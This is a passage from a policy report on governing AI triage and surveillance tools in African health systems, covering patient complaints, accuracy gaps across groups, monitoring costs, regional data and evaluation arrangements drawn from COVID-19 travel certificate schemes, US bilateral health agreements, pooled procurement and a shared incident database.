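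COVID-19 vaccination offers a better model for emergency tools. South Africa and the international COVAX programme set up no-fault schemes that paid people with serious vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove negligence. The idea only partly carries over to AI, because doctors can recognise many vaccine injuries from their symptoms and timing, but a patient harmed by bad advice still has the same disease as before. A scheme for AI would have to rely on the logs, and could start with the clearest cases, such as a confirmed Ebola patient whom the tool had cleared.

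### Complaining without a smartphone

SAHPRA accepts reports from anyone by phone, by email or at its office in Pretoria. Kenya's Data Protection Act lets people complain to the Data Commissioner orally, although only about the use of their data. Neither route requires a smartphone, but patients need to know that an AI tool was involved and which office to contact.

A clinic can tell patients aloud, in their own language, that a computer program helps decide who is seen first. The ministry can offer one toll-free number and a USSD code for complaints, and let people complain in person at any clinic or to any community health worker. The worker who receives the complaint writes it down and gives the person a slip with a reference number. Relatives should be able to complain for someone who is too ill or has died.

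Most patients need a second opinion before they need compensation, so anyone who disputes a low-risk score should be able to see a nurse or doctor the same day. That clinician should examine the patient before looking at the score.

### Who is left out

Women in sub-Saharan Africa are less likely than men to own a phone, and the gap in mobile internet use is wider. Watson and colleagues list the cost of devices and data among the main barriers to digital health. They also warn that models trained on Western data can be inaccurate or biased in Africa, partly because good local datasets are scarce. The drop in models' scores on cases written in Kinyarwanda was modest, but it may be larger for languages with less written text.

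Limited phone access also distorts monitoring. Suppose a tool fails 3% of the 600 patients in a district who have phones and 8% of the 400 who don't. Follow-up calls will show a failure rate of 3%, although the true rate is 5%. Health workers need to visit a sample of the patients they can't phone.

Some of the best evidence on unequal performance comes from CAD4TB. Nzimande and colleagues found that version 7 had an area under the curve (a measure of accuracy equivalent to the C index here) of 0.92 for people aged 15 to 34 but 0.79 for those aged 60 or over. The figure was 0.76 for people who had had tuberculosis before and 0.89 for everyone else, perhaps because old scars can look like active disease.

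The program's overall accuracy was 0.86 for both men and women, which would have satisfied most auditors. But finding 90% of infected people required a cut-off of 29 for men and 7 for women. A single cut-off between the two would miss a larger share of infected women than of infected men. An audit by sex should therefore report how many infected women and men the program misses at the cut-off clinics use.

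A trial can also leave people out. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the Nairobi analysis were over 55, so it provides very little evidence about older people, who are often at greater risk in an epidemic.

### The burden on clinics

Health workers in several poorer countries already fill in dozens of registers, according to *Does a paper-based information system based on a human-centred design (PHISICC) reduce*, a study of reporting time in Nigeria. *Identifying barriers and facilitators in HIV-indicator reporting for different health facility performances* found that some data officers covered more than one clinic, which left some clinics with less of their attention. A weekly form on AI tools would add to this work, and tired staff would probably fill it in badly.

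The platform can automatically count use, missing data, overrides and time to action, so only the review of decisions needs much skilled labour. Reviewing 200 decisions a week at five minutes each takes one clinician about 17 hours, or two days. If each of 200 clinics had to review that many, the work would occupy 83 full-time staff. A central team reviewing 200 decisions a week across the whole network would need only one decision from each clinic.

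The benefit can be large. If those 200 clinics each see 30 patients a day for 300 days a year, the tool makes about 35,000 decisions a week. A rise in its error rate from 5% to 7.5% would add roughly 870 errors a week. Using the running total as well as the weekly limit would catch that rise about four weeks sooner and avoid some 3,500 errors. Many would be trivial, but preventing just a few serious ones would justify two days of a clinician's time.

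One central decision a week cannot show that a particular clinic has a broken thermometer or a badly translated screen, so the team can send extra reviewers to clinics with unusual override rates or missing data. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* recommends more frequent checks for riskier tools. A program that drafts posters might therefore need one review a month, while a triage tool needs weekly checks and a review of every missed case. A ministry that can't spare a clinician for two days a week should not let an AI tool decide who is safe to send home.

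## Dividing the work between national and regional institutions

A health ministry that can't spare a clinician to check an AI tool could share the checking with neighbouring countries. African governments tried this kind of sharing during the pandemic, with two systems that let one country rely on another's COVID-19 test results. For both systems, building the software was easier than getting governments to rely on it.

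### Truck drivers in East Africa

In the spring of 2020, trucks queued for kilometres at East African borders while drivers waited for COVID-19 tests. The East African Community (EAC), a customs union with six members at the time, had already used German funding to set up nine mobile laboratories that could return a result in eight hours. *Mobile laboratories for SARS-CoV-2 diagnostics* (Gehre, Lagu et al., 2021) reports that five members moved laboratories to their borders. By February 2021, seven of these laboratories had processed 280,728 samples.

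A quick result saves time only if the next country accepts it, so ministers agreed on a shared certificate in May 2020. Drivers downloaded an app and registered. Those who tested negative received a numbered certificate showing their name, identity number, test date and laboratory. Officials at any checkpoint could scan its code. The certificate was valid for 14 days unless the driver developed symptoms. The app also tracked the driver's phone along the route, according to the East African Community's *EAC Partner States adopt the EAC Regional Electronic Cargo and Drivers Tracking* (2020). The European Union, Canada and four European governments paid for the system, according to the EEAS's *EAC rolls out regional electronic cargo and driver tracking system* (2020).

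The community announced that its "Partner States" had adopted the system, but only Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and South Sudan signed the ministers' report. Burundi didn't sign, but it deployed a mobile laboratory. Tanzania, which hosted the system at the community's headquarters, didn't sign and isn't listed among the five countries that moved laboratories to their borders. Uganda also ran its own system in DHIS2 at 60 border crossings. According to *Extending and Strengthening Routine DHIS2 Surveillance Systems for COVID-19 Responses*, this system printed a paper pass with the traveller's photo and a code, so drivers didn't need a smartphone.

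On 20 December 2021, Uganda began requiring drivers to take a new test at the border. The East African Business Council (2022) complained that this cost drivers $30 at every crossing. By 10 January, more than 4,500 trucks had stalled at two border posts, according to TradeMark Africa's *Hope on the horizon* (2022). East African Community ministers said the rule deviated from the agreed 14 days. They told members to accept certificates for 14 days from vaccinated drivers and for 72 hours from others, but announced no penalty. Four days later, Uganda agreed to recognise Kenyan certificates for 72 hours and to double its health officers at the two posts to 100, and Kenya offered staff and test kits.

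Uganda had a reasonable medical argument, because a driver who tested negative 13 days earlier could easily have caught the virus since then. The 14-day certificate was a compromise between health and trade, and there was no agreed procedure for a country to tighten the rule when a new variant appeared.

Ten days before Uganda changed its rule, the region's health ministers had approved EACPass, a broader system for all travellers. Laboratories uploaded results to their own health ministry, and only negative results went on to the regional platform. Pilots had begun in Rwanda, Uganda and Burundi by January 2022, according to the East African Community's *EAC Partner States working towards adopting the EACPass* (2022). In *Control, Extract, Legitimate*, Platzky Miller, Sander and Srinivasan (2022) put its peak at about 150,000 users by June 2022, against a target of 20 million. It is harsh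 to judge a system that grew out of a service for truck drivers by that target, but they also found little evidence that the app eased border traffic, and some evidence that drivers without smartphones made the queues worse.

Gehre and colleagues are much more positive, and credit the combination of laboratories and certificates with keeping the regional economy running. Several of them worked for the organisations that ran the programme. Their figures are good evidence that the laboratories were fast, but don't measure what the app added. The app soon became less useful anyway. During 2022, most countries in the region began to accept vaccination certificates instead of negative tests, according to *Regional Evaluation of Two SARS-CoV-2 Antigen Rapid Diagnostic Tests in East Africa*.

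### Trusted Travel

Africa CDC and a technology consortium called PanaBIOS ran the African Union's Trusted Travel system, which began in October 2020. Each government entered its own travel rules. According to slides from ASLM (2021), a society for laboratory medicine, Africa CDC would help settle differences between them, for example if one country accepted five-day-old test results and another only three-day-old ones. Laboratories sent results to a national database that only that country's government could read. Travellers received a code that airlines and border officials could check.

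Kenya was the first country to adopt the system. From 11 January 2021, anyone leaving the country needed a Trusted Travel code (U.S. Embassy Nairobi, *Health Message for U.S. Citizens*, 2021).

The number of countries that followed depends on what counts as adoption. In March 2021, a PanaBIOS spokesperson claimed that 54 countries had adopted the system through African Union decisions, according to AirlineGeeks' *African Union Approves Post-Coronavirus Air Travel System* (2021). That August, ADF Magazine counted at least 16. Africa CDC's *The Journey So Far & the Road Ahead* (2022) explains most of the gap. By January 2022, 49 countries had included the project in their travel rules, but only 21 had completed the full system, from laboratory to border. The figure was still 21 in May, when it included some countries that had not quite finished. A ministry that hears that dozens of countries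 have "adopted" a regional AI tool should ask how many clinics have used it recently.

Trusted Travel showed one clear advantage of working together. Singapore made a single agreement with the African Union, and from 23 May 2022 it could verify vaccination certificates issued through the platform (Singapore Ministry of Transport, *Singapore and the African Union can Digitally Verify Each Other's COVID-19 Vaccination*, 2022). Without the platform, it would have needed a separate arrangement with each country.

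The need for certificates then disappeared. Kenya stopped asking arriving passengers for them in May 2023 (Muriuki, *Kenya drops COVID-19 travel restrictions for travellers*, 2023). Late that year, Africa CDC announced a successor, Trusted Health, an AI-enabled "health wallet" that would extend to 22 countries with more than $100 million in support, according to allAfrica. Africa CDC's February 2026 statement on the African Union's digital health decisions does not mention it. WHO now has its own network for verifying health documents across borders, and the EU is helping to extend it in sub-Saharan Africa (European Commission, *WHO and European Union launch collaboration*, 2025).

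Countries will find it harder to accept each other's AI evaluations than each other's COVID-19 test results. A test certificate recorded only that a named laboratory had found no virus on a given date, and governments still disagreed about how long to trust it. An AI evaluation applies to one version of a model, in certain languages and on certain equipment, so a country has many more grounds for rejecting its neighbour's result.

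### The agreements that exist now

Africa CDC has built a Central Data Repository to combine surveillance, laboratory and programme data from across the continent. allAfrica's *Africa CDC Establishes Central Data Repository to Strengthen Public Health Surveillance* (2026) describes it as "federated", which normally means that each country keeps its own database and shares only agreed data. The Global Fund, an international funder of disease programmes, paid for the repository's development. Countries agree to contribute by signing Africa CDC's Data Sharing Agreement. Ghana has signed, according to Apenkroh's *Ministry of Health partners Africa Centre for Disease Control for data sharing*. In February 2026, the African Union's heads of state "encouraged" the other countries to sign, according to Africa CDC (2026).

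Two continental frameworks would shape what the repository receives. The Primary Health Care Digitalisation Framework promotes health identifiers and national registers, and adds an AI layer called OKAPI to the repository. Africa CDC wants 90% of primary care systems to be digital by 2035, according to allAfrica's *Primary Healthcare Digital Transformation Gains AU and Partner Support* (2026). The Health Data Governance Framework is meant to guide national laws on privacy and data sharing. In 2025 Africa CDC planned to submit it to the African Union's February 2026 summit, according to allAfrica's *Africa Sets Course to Strengthen and Harmonise Health Data Governance*. Member states did not validate the text until October 2026, and the African Union is expected to consider it in 2027, according to allAfrica's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework*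 (2026). Validation means that government representatives have accepted a draft, but it does not change any country's law.

Like the repository, WHO's Regional Health Data Hub, launched in August 2026, combines national data and uses AI for forecasting. WHO's *Progress report on the Framework for integrating country and regional health data* (2025) asks each country to sign a data-sharing agreement with WHO's Africa office. A ministry may therefore have to negotiate two agreements and maintain two connections to send much the same disease counts to two organisations. Since WHO and Africa CDC agreed on one plan and one budget for Ebola, they should be able to offer governments one data agreement and one connection. This would most help countries with only a few data engineers.

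WHO's goal is that by 2030 new threats will be detected within 24 hours of appearing. This goal is not legally binding, and it is far more ambitious than the older legal duty in the International Health Regulations, which require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a potential international emergency. Because that period starts with the assessment, a government does not breach the duty by failing to notice a virus.

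Amendments to the Regulations took effect for most countries in September 2025. They add a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the Regulations. A new committee can advise and support governments but cannot punish them.

The African Medicines Agency has a more direct role in AI because its founding treaty covers medical devices as well as medicines. It supports national regulators and does not replace them. The heads of state reaffirmed in February 2026 that the agency leads on regulatory standards and joint assessments, while Africa CDC leads on pooled purchasing. Africa CDC's director-general, Jean Kaseya, was still campaigning that month for every African Union member to ratify the treaty, according to another Africa CDC statement.

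WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but left its most contested part, on sharing pathogens, to an annex. Under the planned system, countries would share samples and genetic sequences quickly. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half as donations. The agreement cannot open for signature until members adopt the annex, and then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Members were still negotiating the annex when Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* compared the planned system with the specimen agreements the United States was signing separately.

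| Instrument | Legal force | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa CDC Data Sharing Agreement | Applies only to countries that sign | Open for signature |
| Central Data Repository | None of its own; relies on agreements with countries | Launched in January |
| Health Data Governance Framework | Guidance for national laws | Validated draft |
| Primary Health Care Digitalisation Framework | Guidance | Validated, with national plans to follow |
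| WHO Regional Health Data Hub | None of its own; relies on agreements with countries | Launched in August |
| WHO 24-hour detection goal | None | Target for 2030 |
| African Medicines Agency treaty | Binds countries that have ratified it | In force |
| Amended International Health Regulations | Bind nearly every country, without penalties | In force |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Will bind countries that ratify it | Not in force |

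The table gives regional bodies no authority to order a country to adopt an AI tool, stop using one, or hand over records it has not agreed to share.

### The United States' health agreements

During these negotiations, the United States offered governments money on separate terms. Under its America First Global Health Strategy of September 2025, it replaced much of its earlier aid with agreements that set out five-year plans, according to KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation. Kenya signed the first on 4 December 2025. By 19 November 2026, 36 countries had signed, according to Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements*. About two dozen of them are African.

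Many of the agreements come with commitments to share disease data and biological specimens. JURIST's *HRW* summarises a Human Rights Watch review of agreements with seven African countries. If a country fails to share as agreed and does not correct this, its funding can change. The terms vary by country. Kenya's agreement makes information sharing conditional on Kenyan rules, the preamble to Ethiopia's keeps the protection of personal data under Ethiopian law, and Nigeria's refers to a future specimen agreement in an undisclosed appendix.

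According to Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*, the US State Department has published the main texts of several agreements and some of the specimen agreements, but not the related data-sharing agreements. Without those, patients can't find out which records leave the country, how long American agencies may keep them, or whether anyone may use them to train an AI model.

Governments had good reasons to sign. CGTN (2025) reported that four agreements in December 2025, with Madagascar, Sierra Leone, Botswana and Ethiopia, included about $1.4 billion from the United States and more than $900 million from the countries themselves. The US government argued that benchmarks and deadlines would produce results and reduce long-term dependence on aid. A five-year plan was also attractive to ministries that had just seen American money stop without warning.

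The money would also go to governments instead of mainly to non-governmental organisations, as Africa CDC had asked. In 2024, Africa CDC obtained US figures on health spending in each country and showed them to African health ministers. Kaseya says that none of the ministers recognised the amounts. Gwarisa (2026) reports in *Africa CDC Defends Health Data Sovereignty as African States Push Back* that Kaseya at first welcomed the new strategy.

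Kaseya refused to let Africa CDC join the negotiations only as an observer, as the United States had proposed. According to Africanews' *Rising anger in Africa over lopsided US health funding agreements* (2026), he also warned that countries could have to share pathogens and data with no guarantee of fair access to the resulting vaccines or treatments. Zimbabwe left talks over a $367 million agreement partly for such reasons. Gwarisa describes the offer to Zimbabwe a little more favourably, since the country would have gained access to results and technologies from American laboratories. But access to technologies does not include a promise of doses, which the Pandemic Agreement's 20% would provide.

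Peter Waiswa, a Ugandan public health researcher, accepts that surveillance needs to improve. But in AlphaGalileo's *Africa pushes back on US health deals over data, power*, he warns that the US deals could tie up large parts of national budgets and limit how governments respond to new health problems.

Several governments and one court have resisted. Ghana left its negotiations over data and specimens, according to the Center for Global Development, a research organisation. Kenya's High Court suspended the agreement over data privacy, then nullified it in December 2026. Zambia held out for longer, and its talks had reportedly also stalled over access to mining. Zimba (2026) reported in *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data* that in October 2026 the country was preparing to sign a revised agreement without the clauses on patient data and specimens.

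Zambia's result suggests that the United States was willing to give up these clauses to reach a deal, at least with one country. A government that signed early may have accepted terms that a neighbour avoided by waiting. Kenya's case shows that signing quickly does not secure the money if the agreement conflicts with national law. But clinics go without the money while talks continue, and a poorer country may be unable to wait ten months.

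Regional bodies could help countries negotiate better data terms without taking over the negotiations. Africa CDC could publish a minimum set of terms, including a closed list of records, a stated purpose, an end date, publication of the full text, and separate permission for training AI models. A small country could then point to terms that its neighbours also require. Common terms would also reduce the risk, identified in Public Citizen's *America First Global Health Agreements Negotiation Tracker* (2026), that differing terms will undermine a coherent response when a disease crosses borders.

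Africa CDC promises to support countries whether they sign, refuse or renegotiate, so the minimum terms would be advisory. In November 2026 it launched a group of legal experts to help governments with matters such as sharing health data across borders, according to allAfrica's *Africa CDC Launches Health Law and Preparedness Consortium* (2026). The group still has to write its plan for 2027 to 2029, and drafting model data terms would be a useful first task.

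### What to do once and what to do in each country

Countries gain most from sharing work that is expensive and has the same result everywhere. A task should stay national if it requires legal power over people or knowledge of local clinics and languages.

| Work | Once for many countries | In each country |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak intelligence | Scanning news and radio, warning neighbours | Investigating an alert, declaring an outbreak |
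| Data | Code lists, a model sharing agreement | Deciding who sees records, enforcing deletion |
| Testing AI | Shared test cases, pooled results for rare diseases | Checking local languages, equipment and patients |
| Buying | Standard terms, agreed prices | Deciding whether to buy, paying the bills |
| Safety | Collecting reports of failures | Suspending a tool, finding affected patients, compensating them |

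The best example of a shared service is EIOS, WHO's media scanner. More than 125 countries use it, according to allAfrica, and each additional country adds little to the cost because EIOS searches the same websites for all of them. It also requires less of governments than the travel systems did. A ministry can read its alerts without sharing patient records or trusting another country's laboratory, and it can ignore the alerts if it chooses. Shared AI services that start this way will probably spread faster than those that require governments to accept someone else's decisions.

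### Shared evaluation with national approval

Under this proposal, a supplier would apply once to the African Medicines Agency. A team from several national regulators would test a fixed version of the tool and publish the results. Each country would then run a short local check and decide for itself. East African countries have already evaluated two COVID-19 rapid tests jointly, but rapid tests change much less often than AI models.

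The main benefit of testing a tool across countries is a larger sample. Uganda's 20 Ebola cases in 2026 were too few to measure a tool's sensitivity, but seven outbreaks of that size would provide enough. Patients' records can stay in their own countries because the testers can send the model to each national database and collect only the counts of right and wrong answers.

Pooling results across countries can also hide a failure in one of them. If a tool finds 92% of cases in nine countries but only 60% in a tenth, and each country contributes the same number of cases, the combined figure is still almost 89%. The report should therefore give results for each country, language and type of equipment. The local check is still necessary because the report can't cover every clinic's practices and machines.

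If a full evaluation costs $200,000 and a local check $20,000, ten countries working alone would spend $2 million on full evaluations. One shared evaluation and ten local checks would cost $400,000. The supplier should pay most of the cost through a fee, as companies commonly do when they apply to regulators. Small African developers and open-source projects could not afford the fee, so member states would need a fund for them. A donor could contribute to the fund but should not choose which tools the team tests.

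Any country could refuse a tool that passed, and the agency could not stop a country from approving one that failed. The published report would still make such a decision harder to defend in parliament or in court.

A country is more likely to agree to rely on the shared evaluation and then insist on repeating all of it, as Uganda did with its border tests. Under the International Health Regulations, a government that delays travellers or goods for more than 24 hours as an extra health measure must give WHO its public health reasons. A regulator that repeats a shared test of an AI system should likewise publish its reason within 30 days and state when it will finish. It would not be fined for failing to do so, but the other countries could stop automatically recognising its evaluations.

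When outbreak forecasts and chatbots fall outside the agency's mandate, Africa CDC could commission the same team to evaluate them, so that suppliers can't avoid a test by calling their product a public health tool.

### Joint purchasing

African governments can already buy vaccines, medicines and health technologies together through the African Pooled Procurement Mechanism. *African governments pledge funding, pooled procurement and local vaccine manufacture* (Newzroom dot Africa, 2026) reports that governments announced further pooled purchasing agreements at a conference in November 2026. The same mechanism could be used for software, though the benefits would be different.

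Vaccine buyers pool orders mainly to get lower prices, but pooling may save little on an AI platform. In the running budget for 200 clinics, the model accounts for $72,000 of more than $1 million a year. If ten countries together got a 20% discount on the model, each would save $14,400 a year, or about 1.4% of its running costs.

Better contract terms are a greater benefit of buying jointly. A large AI company that would refuse to change its terms for one small ministry has more reason to change them for ten governments. The contract could also require the supplier to keep the same tested version available to all of them, which would keep their shared evaluation useful for longer.

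Each country should pay for its own orders. A levy of perhaps 1% could cover the cost of running the tender. Any government could stay out or buy a different tool until it places an order, after which ordinary contract law applies. That freedom limits the group's bargaining power, since a supplier will offer worse terms for a possible order than for a firm one. Governments could partly solve this by committing to a small minimum purchase.

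Late payment is the main danger. Lightwave says Ghana's ministry took ten months on average to pay its invoices. If a supplier could suspend service to every country when one fell behind on payments, clinics in Malawi might lose their service because Ghana had not paid a bill. The contract should therefore give each country a separate account and forbid the supplier to penalize one country for another's debt. A shared reserve could cover three months of a late payer's bills, and a country that had not repaid the reserve could not place new orders.

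If countries in a region jointly buy a single model, the same mistake may appear in all of them at once, so the tender should select more than one supplier. Most of the African Union's 55 members took years to connect to Trusted Travel or never did, so countries that share languages and trade routes might do better to form smaller groups than to wait for every member to join.

### A common incident database

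Suppose an AI tool makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 100,000 decisions, and someone notices the pattern after three reports. A country with 200 clinics, where the tool makes 35,000 decisions a week in total, would need almost nine weeks on average to collect those reports. Ten such countries sharing reports would need about six days. These figures assume that every mistake is recognised and reported. In practice some will be missed, but this would lengthen both times by the same proportion.

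Each entry should contain the tool's name and version, the language or equipment involved, the kind of error and its consequence. Investigators rarely need a patient's name or village to see that a particular version misreads a certain phrase, so the full record can stay in the country. If the harm is serious, the database's staff should warn every user within a day, even if the cause is still unknown.

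The African Medicines Agency is the natural host for the reports because its staff could also use them to decide which tools to evaluate again. An office with four staff at $30,000 each and $50,000 for software and hosting would cost $170,000 a year, or about $3,100 per country if 55 countries split it equally. Donors would probably offer to pay all of it, as the Global Fund did for Africa CDC's repository. Governments should pay at least the basic costs themselves, because safety warnings should not depend on another country's aid budget.

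Governments may still refuse to report. Gehre and colleagues observed that most East African countries treated even the share of positive COVID-19 tests as sensitive. A minister who has just launched an AI tool has an obvious reason to keep quiet about its failures, and a supplier may threaten to sue a clinic that reports one. Member states could reduce these fears by publishing entries that name the tool but not the country, and by protecting people who report in good faith.

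The database would be more reliable if suppliers had to report as well. Joint contracts and evaluation rules could require every company to enter serious failures from anywhere its tool is used, including outside Africa. Neighbouring countries would then learn of a failure even if the government where it happened did not report it. A supplier that concealed a failure would lose its place in the joint contract, a penalty buyers can apply without a new treaty.

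Countries should also report when they have found nothing, so that a missing report is not taken to mean that there were no problems. A country that sent no reports for six months could lose access to the detailed entries until it resumed reporting. It should still get the urgent warnings, because its patients did not choose to stop reporting.
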